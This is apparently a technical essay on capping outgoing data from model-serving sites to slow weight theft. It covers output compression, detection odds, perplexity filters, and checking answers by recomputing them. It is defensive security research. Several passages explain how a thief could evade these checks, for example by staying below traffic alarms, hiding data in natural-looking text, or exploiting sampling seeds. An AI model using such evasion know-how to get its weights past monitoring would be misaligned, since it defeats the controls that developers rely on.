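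A leading model served to the public from a large site is both the hardest case and the most common. For a theft of 1 TB to take 90 days, the site's cap would again have to be 129 kB per second, but the site in the earlier example sends out 4.6 MB per second on average. The provider would have to cut its outgoing data 36-fold to fit the average under the cap, and 72-fold to have twofold headroom.

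## How far can legitimate output be shrunk?

If a provider can send the same answers in fewer bytes, it can lower its output cap, and stealing the weights then takes longer by the same factor. A large public site needs a 72-fold reduction to reach the 90-day target. Some of that can come from keeping text inside the boundary, and the rest has to come from compression.

### What can stay inside

The gateway outside the boundary already has every prompt, so the provider can also shorten answers that repeat text from the prompt. For example, a coding agent that changes three lines of a file may write out the whole file again, and the provider could send the gateway only the changes.

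Reasoning that users don't see can stay on the inference servers. Greenblatt pointed out in Redwood Research's post that later requests may refer back to this reasoning, so the servers would have to store it under an identifier that those requests can include. Providers that show users the full reasoning, as DeepSeek does, would have to hide it or send a summary instead.

A provider can also have the model write several drafts and then send out only the best one. With eight drafts, seven eighths of the generated text is never sent out. This doesn't shorten the final answer, but it improves quality without raising the cap. Greenblatt suggested storing the rejected drafts and having another AI monitor them.

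Agents may allow the largest reduction in the text sent out, provided their files and tools are inside the boundary. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens during a long task and returns 2,000 tokens of finished work sends out 1% of what it writes. Greenblatt proposed subsidising heavy customers to run their work on servers next to the model. That arrangement doesn't help customers who want an agent to work on their own computers, and tools that fetch web pages or install software still send requests to the internet, which have to count toward the cap.

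Greenblatt argued for these measures without measuring how much each would save. A provider could find out from its own logs.

### Sending only what a weaker model fails to predict

Ordinary compression programs help only a little. In *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, Adler and Tang (2026) measured a compression ratio of 0.46 on Wikipedia text with gzip and 0.078 with a small open language model, Llama 3.1 8B.

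The method that makes this possible is arithmetic coding. Sender and receiver run the same language model, which gives every possible next token a probability. A token with probability p costs

−log2(p) bits

so a token that the model considers almost certain costs almost nothing, while one with a probability of 0.001 costs about 10 bits.

The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part for the actual token, divides that part in the same way for the next token, and continues to the end of the text. It then sends a binary number in the final interval. The receiver makes the same divisions and can tell at each step which token's part contains the number.

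Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the answer is "The capital is Paris":

| Token | Probability from the shared model | Cost in bits | Width of the remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| capital | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.125 |
| is | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Paris | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.095 |

The total is about 3.4 bits. The same sentence takes 160 bits as text, or 68 bits as four 17-bit token numbers. According to *Information Capacity* (2025), a real message needs a whole number of bits, plus one more to avoid ambiguity at the edges of the interval, so this one would round up to 4 bits and take 5 in all.

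Arithmetic coding can turn any good predictor into a compressor. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used a model trained mainly on text to shrink pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size. The standard image format PNG shrank them to 58.5%, so the model's files were only about a quarter smaller. Arithmetic coding therefore does much less for a provider that sells images than for one that sells text.

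### Greenblatt's two data centres

The leading model cannot be the shared model, because the receiver is outside the boundary. Greenblatt's design uses a weaker model that the developer can afford to lose, such as an open model or one from an earlier generation. The steps are:

1. An outer data centre receives the user's prompt, gives it an identifier and passes both to the inner data centre, along with a seed, a number from which both sides can generate the same random choices.
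2. The leading model, which exists only in the inner centre, writes the answer.
3. The inner centre compresses the answer with the weaker model and sends out the result with the identifier.
4. The outer centre, which has its own copy of the weaker model, decodes the answer and sends it to the user as ordinary text.

The user still gets the leading model's exact words. The weaker model affects only how many bits it takes to send them, so the developer would train it to imitate the leading model. Greenblatt also suggested training the leading model to write shorter answers and to stay close to what the weaker one predicts, as long as quality hardly drops. The aim is much the same as in speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them.

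The seed matters because services usually pick tokens partly at random. Without it, the inner centre has to send the outcome of each random choice, which costs bits even if the weaker model is a perfect imitation. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this randomness as the effective number of choices for the next token. At the start of an answer it was about 12 in some base models and as low as 1.2 after the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. With 1.2 choices, the minimum average cost is

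log2(1.2) ≈ 0.26 bits per token

Greenblatt hoped for 0.1 bits, which would require about 1.07 choices without a seed. Yang and colleagues found that the number of choices usually falls as an answer gets longer, so long answers may come closer to this figure. With a seed, the outer centre can reproduce many of the random choices itself, although Greenblatt was unsure which coding scheme would make the best use of this.

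Fabien Roger tested the design on a small scale for the same post. He trained a larger Pythia model on the answers in Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with example answers, and then trained a smaller Pythia model to imitate the larger one. On new questions, the smaller model's predictions were good enough to compress the larger model's answers to less than 1 bit per token.

The larger model always chose its most probable token, so if the smaller model had predicted it perfectly, the compressed text would have needed no bits. All the bits it did need came from the smaller model's errors. A real service that samples at random without a shared seed would need more. Compression improved when both models grew and the gap between them stayed the same. Even so, Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits per token unlikely without further measures, such as training the larger model to be more predictable. He called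 a hundredfold compression plausible but described himself as "radically uncertain".

### Tests on real conversations

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* provides much better evidence, because Rinberg's team compressed real chatbot conversations. The shared model was Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is open and has 7 billion parameters. The team sorted LMSYS-Chat, a collection of a million conversations, into 50 topics and trained a small adapter for each of ten topics. Sender and receiver would both hold all the adapters and use the one that fits the conversation.

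Using the right adapter instead of none lowered the average ratio from 0.18 to 0.09 on LMSYS-Chat and from 0.17 to 0.10 on WildChat. The receiver has to choose the adapter before it can read the answer, so a more realistic test is to choose it from the prompt alone. That gave a ratio of 0.10 on both collections.

On LMSYS-Chat, choosing an adapter automatically from the prompt found the right topic only 55% of the time. This worked almost as well as always choosing the right adapter, because even the wrong adapters lowered the average compression ratio to 0.13. More than half of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning how chatbots write in general. On Wikipedia text, adapters reduced the compressed size by only 16%.

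These ratios compare the compressed size to the size of the token numbers, not to bytes of text. Mistral's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, so each token number takes just under 15 bits. With the adapter chosen from the prompt, LMSYS-Chat took 1.45 bits per token. Compared with four bytes (32 bits) of text per token, that is a ratio of about 0.045, or a 22-fold reduction. The true reduction is probably somewhat smaller, since a smaller vocabulary tends to have shorter tokens.

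### Rewriting answers more briefly

Further reductions require changing the answer. Rinberg's team had Claude Opus 4.5 solve problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, and then rewrite each solution as briefly as possible while keeping enough information to infer the result. With Mistral as the compressor, the original solutions had a compression ratio of 0.073. Choosing the most compressible of ten solutions lowered the ratio to 0.063. A brief rewrite lowered it to 0.039, and choosing the best of ten rewrites lowered it to 0.034. Rewriting saved even more on MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks.

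The rewrites were about a quarter as long as the originals but compressed less well, because most of the text removed was predictable wording such as "Step 1". In a typical example from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2,100-character solution compressed to 5.3% of its size, and its 590-character rewrite to 9.5%. The total compressed size still fell by about half.

Against the 15-bit baseline, 0.034 is about half a bit per token of the original answer. Choosing the most compressible version changed accuracy on AIME by only a few percentage points, but the team did not test whether people found the short versions as clear or useful as the originals. A student who wants an explanation, for example, may need the wording that rewriting removes.

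### Ten yes-or-no answers

The most extreme scheme in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* sends ten bits across the boundary instead of text. Haiku, outside the boundary, attempts the problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. Opus, inside, answers each question with one bit, and Haiku uses the answers to revise its solution. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because a copy of Haiku running inside can generate the same ones.

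The team tested problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus had got right. With the ten answers, Haiku solved 23–72% of these problems on easier tests, such as school mathematics, and 7–38% on harder tests, such as AIME and Humanity's Last Exam. Opus's solutions to AIME problems averaged 1,083 tokens, or about 18,000 bits at 16.6 bits per token, so the ratio of the ten bits of answers to a full solution was 0.0006. For the short programs in MBPP, the ratio was 0.0037.

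Most of the improvement did not come from Opus. The team also had Haiku answer its own questions, which needs no communication at all:

| Test | Problems | Haiku answers itself | Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
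| AIME | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| MBPP | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

Across all 557 problems, Haiku corrected about 19% on its own and 21% with Opus's answers, so about nine tenths of the recovery came from Haiku checking its own work. The 72% figure comes from only 12 problems.

Even the two extra points are uncertain. According to the main text, Opus could see the correct answer when it replied, but according to an appendix, it worked from its own solution. In another variant, Opus certainly used its own solution, and a judge could end the questioning early. Average recovery in that variant, on a broader set of problems, was 22.0% with Opus and 21.9% without.

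The questions are probably the weak point. On programming tasks, Haiku often asked about details such as error handling when the bug was somewhere else, and asking 100 questions instead of ten helped little. When Opus wrote the questions as well as the answers, recovery on MBPP rose to 51.5%, but the server would then have to send out the questions too. Some problems don't suit the format at all. For example, a model that cannot calculate the square root of 17 will not get the decimals by asking a few general questions about its method.

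The revised answers can also be worse than the originals. On the easier tests and MBPP, Haiku had up to 11% of the problems it had originally solved wrong after the questioning. Rinberg writes in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that the scheme is not ready for production, and that errors would at least have to be detectable.

### What each reduction does to the cap

The figures below apply these results to the provider whose best model generates 4 TB of text a day at ten sites. The cap is twice the average output, and the thief needs to move 1 TB.

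| What leaves the site | Reported ratio and baseline | Bits per original token | Cap for one site | Time through one site | Time through all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | none | 32 | 9.3 MB/s | 30 hours | 3 hours |
| Token numbers | none | 17 | 4.9 MB/s | 2.4 days | 6 hours |
| Arithmetic coding, no adapter | 0.18 of 15 bits | 2.7 | 780 kB/s | 15 days | 36 hours |
| Adapter chosen from the prompt | 0.10 of 15 bits | 1.45 | 420 kB/s | 28 days | 2.8 days |
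| Best possible choice of adapter | 0.09 of 15 bits | 1.37 | 400 kB/s | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| Roger's upper figure | none | 1 | 290 kB/s | 40 days | 4 days |
| Best of ten brief rewrites | 0.034 of 15 bits | 0.5 | 150 kB/s | 79 days | 8 days |
| Greenblatt's hope | none | 0.1 | 29 kB/s | 400 days | 40 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers, short programs | 0.0037 of 17 bits | 0.06 | 18 kB/s | 650 days | 65 days |

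Lossless compression with adapters would make a cap around one site useful. Even if the thief used all ten sites, a defender who needs two days would have barely enough time. For a single rack running a model like Kimi K3, the same compression would lengthen the transfer of 1 TB from 16 days to about 11 months. If the thief can compress the weights to 200 GB, every time in the table is five times shorter.

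Compression that leaves the answers unchanged is not enough on its own to reach the 90-day target for a site. But if two thirds of the site's output turned out to be reasoning that could stay inside, the cap could fall to about 140 kB/s, and stealing the weights would take 83 days.

Rinberg's own conversions are similar. For a 1 TB model and 1 TB of output a day, he calculates that the shrunken output would take five days to equal the model's size with arithmetic coding, 10 with adapters, 20 with rewriting and 250 with yes-or-no answers. He counts two bytes per token, which roughly matches the baselines of his ratios, and he leaves no headroom.

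The yes-or-no figures assume that the scheme works for every answer. Rinberg's team proposed using rewriting or lossless compression when it fails, and those answers would soon make up most of the compressed output. If half the output still needed 1.45 bits per token, the average could not fall below about 0.73 bits, and the cap could be halved at most.

### Making both ends agree

Arithmetic coding fails if the two copies of the weaker model give even slightly different probabilities. The receiver then decodes a wrong token, which changes the context for every token after it. Such differences are common because chips often round numbers in a different order depending on their design, software or the batch size.

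Adler and Tang compressed 100 Wikipedia articles and 50 short pieces of a novel on one Apple laptop and tried to decode them on another with a different chip. Ordinary arithmetic coding recovered none of the files. Their method rounds the probabilities to a coarse scale and adds "helper bits" that indicate which way the receiver should round in doubtful cases. All the files decoded correctly once the scale was coarse enough, but on their main Wikipedia test that setting raised the ratio from 0.078 to 0.249. The same increase would cut the 28 days for one site to about nine.

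A provider can do better than two unmatched laptops because it chooses the hardware on both sides. In *Waiting to Decompress*, Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues recommend a fixed batch size, which keeps the order of calculations the same. UW SyFI Lab's *Meet LLMc* (2025) describes a compressor that uses software to keep results consistent and stores each token's rank in the model's list of predictions instead of coding its exact probability. Rinberg's team tried helper bits and error checks on transcripts of its yes-or-no questions and needed 0.75 bits per token, compared with a theoretical minimum of 0.45. With the same overhead, the site's 28 days would become about 17.

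Occasional failures are tolerable if the receiver can detect them, for example with a short checksum, and ask for the answer again as token numbers. Resending 1% of answers this way would add an average of 0.17 bits per token, or about 12% to the adapter figure.

### The cost of computing and streaming

The sender and receiver both have to run the weaker model on every answer. Kipf and colleagues used a half-billion-parameter model to compress about 59 kB of text per second on one NVIDIA L40S chip. Their method cost more than 100 times as much as the most expensive ordinary compressor they tested, and they concluded that it makes little sense for stored files today.

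A company that sells the text can compare the cost of compression with the price it charges. At their price of $0.80 an hour, compressing a million tokens costs about 1.5 cents, or 3 cents including decoding if that costs the same. Claude Sonnet 5 costs $10 per million output tokens. A model the size of Mistral-7B might cost 14 times as much to run, which is still about 4% of that price. But the weaker model also has to read the prompt to predict the answer well, and agents can have 60 tokens of prompt for every token of output. Caching would reduce the cost of reading prompts, but that could still be the largest expense. A stronger shared model would predict better, but running one as large as Kimi K3 on both sides could cost nearly as much as running the leading model.

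Streaming adds packet overhead. Ten tokens at 1.45 bits each take less than two bytes, but if each group of ten is sent in its own packet, the 80 bytes of headers add 64 bits per token, twice the size of plain text.

Greenblatt's solution is to put ten tokens from each of, say, 128 answers into one message. The same headers then add only 0.5 bits per token, and a purpose-built protocol with 8- or 16-bit identifiers could make the overhead much smaller. At 50 tokens per second, users would see new text every fifth of a second, a delay they would hardly notice. The sender should also avoid closing the arithmetic code after every group, since the rounding and the extra bit would add about 0.15 bits per token.

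### Answers that do not compress

Compression makes a node's maximum output harder to predict, because the byte count then also depends on what customers ask for. In the tests with adapters chosen from the prompt, WildChat topics ranged from 0.59 to 2.04 bits per token, so a change in the mix of conversations could raise the output by 40% without any change in the number of tokens.

Random passwords, encryption keys and encoded files hardly compress. A customer who requests them in bulk uses more than ten times the usual allowance per token, and a hostile customer could do this on purpose to slow the service for others. A provider would need to limit each customer's compressed output as well as the total, and delay answers that compress unusually poorly when the boundary is busy.

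## What does a slower transfer buy the defender?

The delay from a cap helps only if someone notices the theft and cuts the connection in time, or if the weights lose their value before the thief has all of them.

### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* distinguishes three speeds of theft. A fast theft is over before people can react, for instance when the attacker controls 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, so a security team has a chance to find and stop it. A slow theft takes months or years, and the model may be outdated by the time the thief has all the weights.

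Rinberg, the paper's lead author, expects a cap to turn fast thefts into intermediate ones. Monitoring then has to turn intermediate thefts into slow ones, by forcing a thief who wants to avoid detection to send less than the cap allows. The cap around one rack is low enough to make a theft intermediate, since 1 TB takes 16 days to get through. The cap around a large site is borderline, since 1 TB takes 30 hours.

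Defenders cannot count on much delay between the break-in and the start of the transfer. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the intrusions that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. Criminals who break into a network often hand their access to a second group. The median time before this handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

How soon a model is outdated depends on what the thief wants it for. Rinberg gives two years as an example. A company that wanted to compete with the developer might lose interest much sooner, while a group that wanted help with a weapon could still use an old model.

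A long transfer also gives the developer time to change the weights. Brown and colleagues tested a defence that rearranges the weights at intervals so that pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together, while the model behaves exactly as before. They found an easy way to make a single stolen layer usable again, but recovering a whole model was much harder, so the defence may still be useful.

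### The chance of getting caught

Brown and colleagues also built a simple model of detection. They assumed that the thief hides stolen data in answers to accounts the thief controls, so the transfer time in days is

T = effective size / (daily output per user × accounts × usable share)

The usable share is the fraction of those answers that can carry stolen data without looking odd. If the defender has the same chance p of detecting the theft every day, the thief succeeds with probability

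(1 − p)^T

For a service like ChatGPT, they assumed 100 million daily users who each receive 10 pages of text (30 kB) a day. They guessed that a thief could control up to 200,000 accounts without arousing suspicion and use up to 10% of the text those accounts receive. That gives the thief up to 600 MB a day, one five-thousandth of the 3 TB the service sends out. With the weights compressed from 3.6 TB to about 113 GB, the theft would take 188 days at that rate. If every user also received one image a day, it would take less than four days.

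Their value for p was 0.1%, on the grounds that attackers would adjust their activity to keep it low. At that level, the 188-day theft succeeds 83% of the time. Higher values of p give very different results:

| Transfer time | Thief succeeds, p = 0.1% | Thief succeeds, p = 1% | Thief succeeds, p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 10 days | 99% | 90% | 60% |
| 100 days | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |
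| 200 days | 82% | 13% | 0.004% |

Doubling the transfer time squares the thief's chance of success, which makes little difference while that chance is close to 100%. If the daily chance of detection, p, is 1%, a cap that stretches the theft from one day to 10 lowers the thief's chance only from 99% to 90%. When p is small, the thief's chance depends almost entirely on p × T, where T is the transfer time in days, so doubling the daily chance of detection helps about as much as halving the cap.

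Mandiant's figures give some idea of a realistic daily chance of discovery. The median time between a break-in and its discovery in 2025 was 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage, according to Kutscher. If the daily chance were constant, these medians would correspond to about 4.8% and 0.6%. The table's last column therefore roughly describes an average intrusion, while even 1% is optimistic for espionage. At 0.6%, a 100-day theft would succeed more than half the time.

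These medians probably understate how long detection takes, because they leave out undiscovered intrusions. In 48% of cases, the victims first heard of the intrusion from someone outside, and outsiders might see no sign of a quiet theft of weights. But Mandiant's figures cover all kinds of networks, and unusual behaviour should stand out more on a serving node, which does one predictable job.

Some intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. Kutscher warns that many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so they can no longer see how such an intrusion began. A defender who relies on a cap to stretch a theft to 200 days should keep traffic records for longer than that.

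### Why the daily chance is not constant

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out how the thief's activity affects detection. With a constant p, the thief should always send as fast as possible, because a faster transfer shortens the exposure without raising p. In reality, faster transfers are usually easier to notice.

Suppose a theft at the full rate of the cap takes 10 days, with a 5% chance of detection each day. If the thief slows down to a tenth of that rate, the outcome depends on how much harder the theft becomes to detect:

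| Daily chance of detection | p at a tenth of the speed | Success at full speed (10 days) | Success at a tenth (100 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not depend on speed | 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| Proportional to speed | 0.5% | 60% | 61% |
| Proportional to speed squared | 0.05% | 60% | 95% |

An alarm that compares total traffic with its usual level probably behaves more like the last row. It catches large jumps but misses small increases, because legitimate traffic also fluctuates. A thief would therefore transfer the weights slowly, at a rate just below the level that triggers the alarm.

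The days are not independent either. A monitoring system that misses the theft on Monday will probably miss the same traffic on Tuesday. Suppose the defender's system has a 50% chance of being able to see this kind of theft at all, and a 10% daily chance of detecting it if it can. The chance of detection on the first day is 5%, as in the table, but the thief still succeeds about 50% of the time after 200 days, instead of 0.004%. If the system cannot see the theft, extra time helps only by allowing for an audit or a lucky accident.

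The defender also has to detect the theft early enough to stop it. If staff need 24 hours after an alarm to find and cut the right connection, they can stop a 30-hour transfer only if the alarm comes in the first six hours.

### Would a theft at full speed stop the service?

A reader of *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* objected that the usual calculation, which divides the size of the weights by the cap, assumes an implausible theft. If the thief used the entire channel for a day, every customer's request would fail, and someone would surely notice. On this view, the important factors are how much spare room the cap leaves and how long the thief can get away with an obvious attack.

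Rinberg agreed that people would notice, but said the cap limits the loss even if nobody is watching or the monitoring fails. He doubted that a thief would take over all the traffic and suggested scaling the transfer time to whatever share seems realistic.

The objection is correct about the most obvious thefts, but a less obvious one can take only twice as long. A site with a cap at twice its average output has half the cap to spare. A thief could use that half to send 1 TB in 60 hours instead of 30, without displacing any answers. The traffic counters would show twice the normal output, but customers would see nothing wrong.

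A tighter cap slows this kind of thief much more than one who uses the whole cap. If the same site capped its output at 20% above the average, the spare room would shrink from 400 GB to 80 GB a day, and sending 1 TB would take 12.5 days instead of 2.5. A theft that used the whole cap would take 50 hours instead of 30.

Even when a fault affects customers, its cause can stay hidden for weeks. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) describes a bug that degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the bug affected 16% of the model's requests in the worst hour and that the problems initially looked like normal variation. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic admitted that the faults had gone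 unnoticed internally for too long.

A bug is an imperfect comparison, since nobody was trying to hide it and most of the affected answers were probably still readable. If paying customers received stolen data instead of answers, they would complain within minutes. But a thief can avoid complaints by sending the data to their own accounts.

### If the thief can use only part of the output

When a thief can use only a share of what the cap allows, the transfer time grows in proportion. For 1 TB of weights and the caps calculated earlier:

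| Share of the cap the thief can use | One rack | One site | All ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 days | 30 hours | 3 hours |
| 10% | 5 months | 12.5 days | 30 hours |
| 1% | 4 years | 4 months | 12.5 days |

At 1%, even the fleet-wide theft takes long enough for people to respond. If a thief steals from a single site and has a 1% chance of being detected each day, the chance of success falls from 99% at the full cap to 88% at a tenth of the cap and 28% at a hundredth.

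The defender can reduce the usable share by inspecting the answers. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes using a language model to measure how predictable each outgoing text is and holding back the improbable ones. Raw weights written out as text would look like gibberish, so the filter would hold them back immediately. Many false alarms are tolerable because the provider can still release flagged answers within a small daily quota. With a quota of 100 MB a day, 2 TB of weights would take 20,000 days to send.

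A skilled thief can get around such a filter by hiding the data in text that reads naturally. The 10% that Brown and colleagues assumed is an estimate of how much data such text can hide.

### Recomputing the answers

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a stricter test that checks whether the model would have generated the exact answer the server sent. With the same prompt, settings and random seed, an uncompromised server should produce almost the same tokens every time.

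In the proposed system, a gateway outside the inference servers records every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server with its own copy of the model checks a random sample. It processes each sampled answer in a single pass, instead of generating it again, and calculates which token the model should have picked at every position.

Some honest tokens fail to match because of rounding differences. In the researchers' experiments, this left the choice open at only about 2% of positions. The checker estimates how likely each recorded token is, given the seed and normal rounding errors, and flags those below a threshold. If k tokens pass at some position, a thief who wants to avoid being flagged can convey at most

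log2(k) bits

there. When only one token passes, that is zero.

The researchers tested four open models with 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat and answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the output's capacity, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. A freely chosen token could carry about 16 bits, so 0.5% is about 0.08 bits per token. In the paper's example of a 1 TB model and 1 TB of traffic a day, the transfer time rises from about one day to more than 200 days.

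The 200-fold slowdown is relative to a thief who could send gibberish. A thief limited to natural-looking text could hide data equal to 10% of the text's size, by Brown and colleagues' figure, or about 3.2 bits in a four-byte token. The check slows that thief by a factor of about 40.

A cap of 9.3 MB per second at the large site lets through about 200 billion tokens of plain text a day. At 0.08 bits per token, the thief gets 2 GB a day and needs 500 days to take 1 TB. Using all ten sites and compressing the weights to 200 GB would reduce that to 10 days.

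### How many honest answers fail the check?

The paper's abstract puts the false-positive rate below 10⁻² (1%), but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). The graphs show the rate in percent, so 0.01% is probably the intended figure.

The false-positive rate is also per token, and counts only honest tokens that the checker labels "dangerous". Up to another 0.5% of honest tokens are "suspicious", meaning they don't fit the seed but are among the model's eight most likely choices at that position. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one token labeled "dangerous", rising to more than 99% at a rate of 1%.

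A provider that wanted to block every failed answer would therefore have to regenerate about one in 20 answers. If it released them all instead, a thief at the large site could send out about 20 GB a day, or 1 TB in 50 days. Blocking would also require checking every answer before it leaves. Reading text takes several times less compute than writing it, but agents' long prompts could still make the checks use a lot of compute.

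Checking a random sample of messages afterward takes much less work. If 1% of messages carry stolen data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The total number of such messages matters more than the speed of the theft. A thief needs 500 million messages of 2 kB each to send 1 TB. A defender who checks one message in 10 million would expect to examine 50 of those, whether the theft takes a week or a year.

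But checks after the fact only detect the theft, and the thief keeps whatever has already left. A thief who doesn't mind being flagged can send as fast as the cap allows until someone intervenes, so the cap has to be low enough to give the defender time to check the sample and respond. The checks force a thief who wants to stay hidden to send more slowly than that.

The limit of 0.5% may also be too optimistic for a real service. The researchers measured it on ordinary prompts and concede that an attacker might find prompts that leave more choices open. When they sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers branched at about 5% of positions, compared with 0.2% for a small model on their own machines, and more natural variation leaves more room to hide data. Results got slightly worse as prompts grew to 12,000 tokens, and the paper didn't test the much longer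 prompts that coding agents use. It also didn't test speculative decoding, which many providers use and which can make more tokens acceptable.

### What the defender has to trust

Checking answers by recomputing them requires the defender to trust much more than a counter on a cable. The gateway must record every message correctly, and nobody must be able to alter the records later. The attacker must also be unable to predict which answers the defender will check, or to send signals in other ways, such as through the timing of messages.

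The attacker must not be able to choose the seeds either, because choosing among honest answers is a way to send information. The paper's main text allows outside attackers to set the seeds, but an appendix rules this out and recommends that providers not let users choose them.

The checking server is the most delicate part. It holds a full copy of the weights, so it is another target for theft, but it needs to send out only its verdicts, so its output can be capped far more tightly than an inference server's. Its verdicts must also stay reliable when an attacker controls the inference servers. If the same system installs software on both, one break-in could compromise both. The proposed safeguards are separate hardware, independent teams and simpler code, which is feasible because the checker doesn't have to be fast.

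A provider may find the checks worthwhile even if it considers weight theft unlikely, because they also reveal faulty servers. They might have helped Anthropic find the August 2025 bugs sooner.

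## Will the comparison stay favourable as usage grows?

A cap on outgoing data that slows theft of the weights today will stop doing so if the amount of text customers need grows much faster than the weights. In 2024, Greenblatt gave an economic reason to expect the two to stay fairly close in size, at least for a developer's best model. Since then, the amount of text has grown roughly as he guessed, but the size of the weights has not.

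### The lifetime argument

The Chinchilla scaling law, published in 2022, describes how best to divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size and training text. The best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters should train on about 20 trillion tokens.

A developer that expects customers to use far more tokens than that would do better to spend more on training and offer a better model. In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt therefore expected a company's best model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps far fewer. Most of those tokens would be in prompts, which don't have to leave the servers.

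Greenblatt left the arithmetic rough, but it is easy to fill in. A token takes about three times as much computation in training as in use. A developer that spends equally on both would therefore process about 60 tokens per parameter over the model's life. If a tenth of them are output, the text comes to

60 × 10% × 4 bytes = 24 bytes per parameter

A parameter takes up half a byte to two bytes, so the model would write 12 to 48 times as much data as its weights contain. At the 0.1 bits per token Greenblatt hoped for, the total would be at most 15% of the size of the weights. If the model generated 100 times as many tokens as it was trained on, which is his upper limit, the plain text would be 400 to 1,600 times the size of the weights.

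### A book for every person

Greenblatt also made a rough estimate for GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. He assumed that GPT-4's weights took up 1 TB when compressed and that each new generation would use 100 times as much training compute. Under the Chinchilla law, that means ten times as many parameters and ten times as many training tokens. GPT-5 would then take up 10 TB and GPT-6 100 TB.

For the output, he imagined GPT-6 writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for everyone on Earth:

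100,000 × 8 billion = 8 × 10^14 tokens

All these books would take up 10 TB at 0.1 bits per token, a tenth the size of the weights. As plain text they would take up 3,200 TB, or 32 times the weights. At the 1.45 bits per token that Rinberg's team later measured on real conversations, they would take up 145 TB, or 1.45 times the weights.

Greenblatt chose the books only to give a sense of scale, but he later compared them with a real figure from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. If GPT-4 wrote a tenth of those, it produced about 2 trillion tokens in six months. If output grew tenfold with each generation, it would reach 200 trillion tokens for GPT-6, a quarter of the figure for the books.

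He acknowledged that more efficient training methods could make GPT-6 much smaller than 100 TB, and that developers might need to protect smaller models too.

### What happened to the output

Google has published the longest series of token counts. *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) gives its monthly volume for three successive springs, and *Is Token Consumption Growth Slowing Down?* (Tunguz, 2025) adds two figures in between.

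| Date | Tokens processed per month | Average monthly increase since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 9.7 trillion | |
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | 39 trillion |
| July 2025 | 980 trillion | 250 trillion |
| October 2025 | 1,300 trillion | 107 trillion |
| May 2026 | 3,200 trillion | 271 trillion |

The volume grew about 50-fold in the first year and almost sevenfold in the second. Tunguz noticed the smaller increases in autumn 2025 and suggested several causes, including a shortage of data centres and limits on free users. The slowdown didn't last. Pichai said in *Q4 earnings call* that volume on Google's APIs rose from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to 10 billion in the fourth, and Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) reported more than 16 billion. In October 2026, Rijo reported nearly 32 billion, about 4.6 times the volume a year earlier.

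If a tenth of Google's tokens in May 2026 were output, its models would take two and a half months at that rate to generate the equivalent of Greenblatt's book for every person. If 2% were output, they would take about a year. In both cases, the text would come from many different models.

A better test is the output of one leading model. The example provider whose best model outputs 4 TB a day would generate about 180 trillion tokens in six months, close to Greenblatt's 200 trillion. The example is hypothetical, but its total output is in line with estimates for the largest companies.

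Greenblatt's figure for the weights was much further off. The weights of leading closed models probably take up 1 to 6 TB, compared with the 100 TB he calculated for GPT-6. If the example model had 3 TB of weights, it would send out about 730 TB of text in six months, or 240 times the size of its weights. At 1.45 bits per token, the output would be 11 times the size of the weights. At 0.1 bits per token, it would be 2.3 TB, which is less than the weights.

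The output is therefore still within a few orders of magnitude of the weights, as Greenblatt predicted. But keeping a popular model's lifetime output smaller than its weights would require better compression, without changing the answers, than anyone has shown on real conversations.

### Why the weights stayed small

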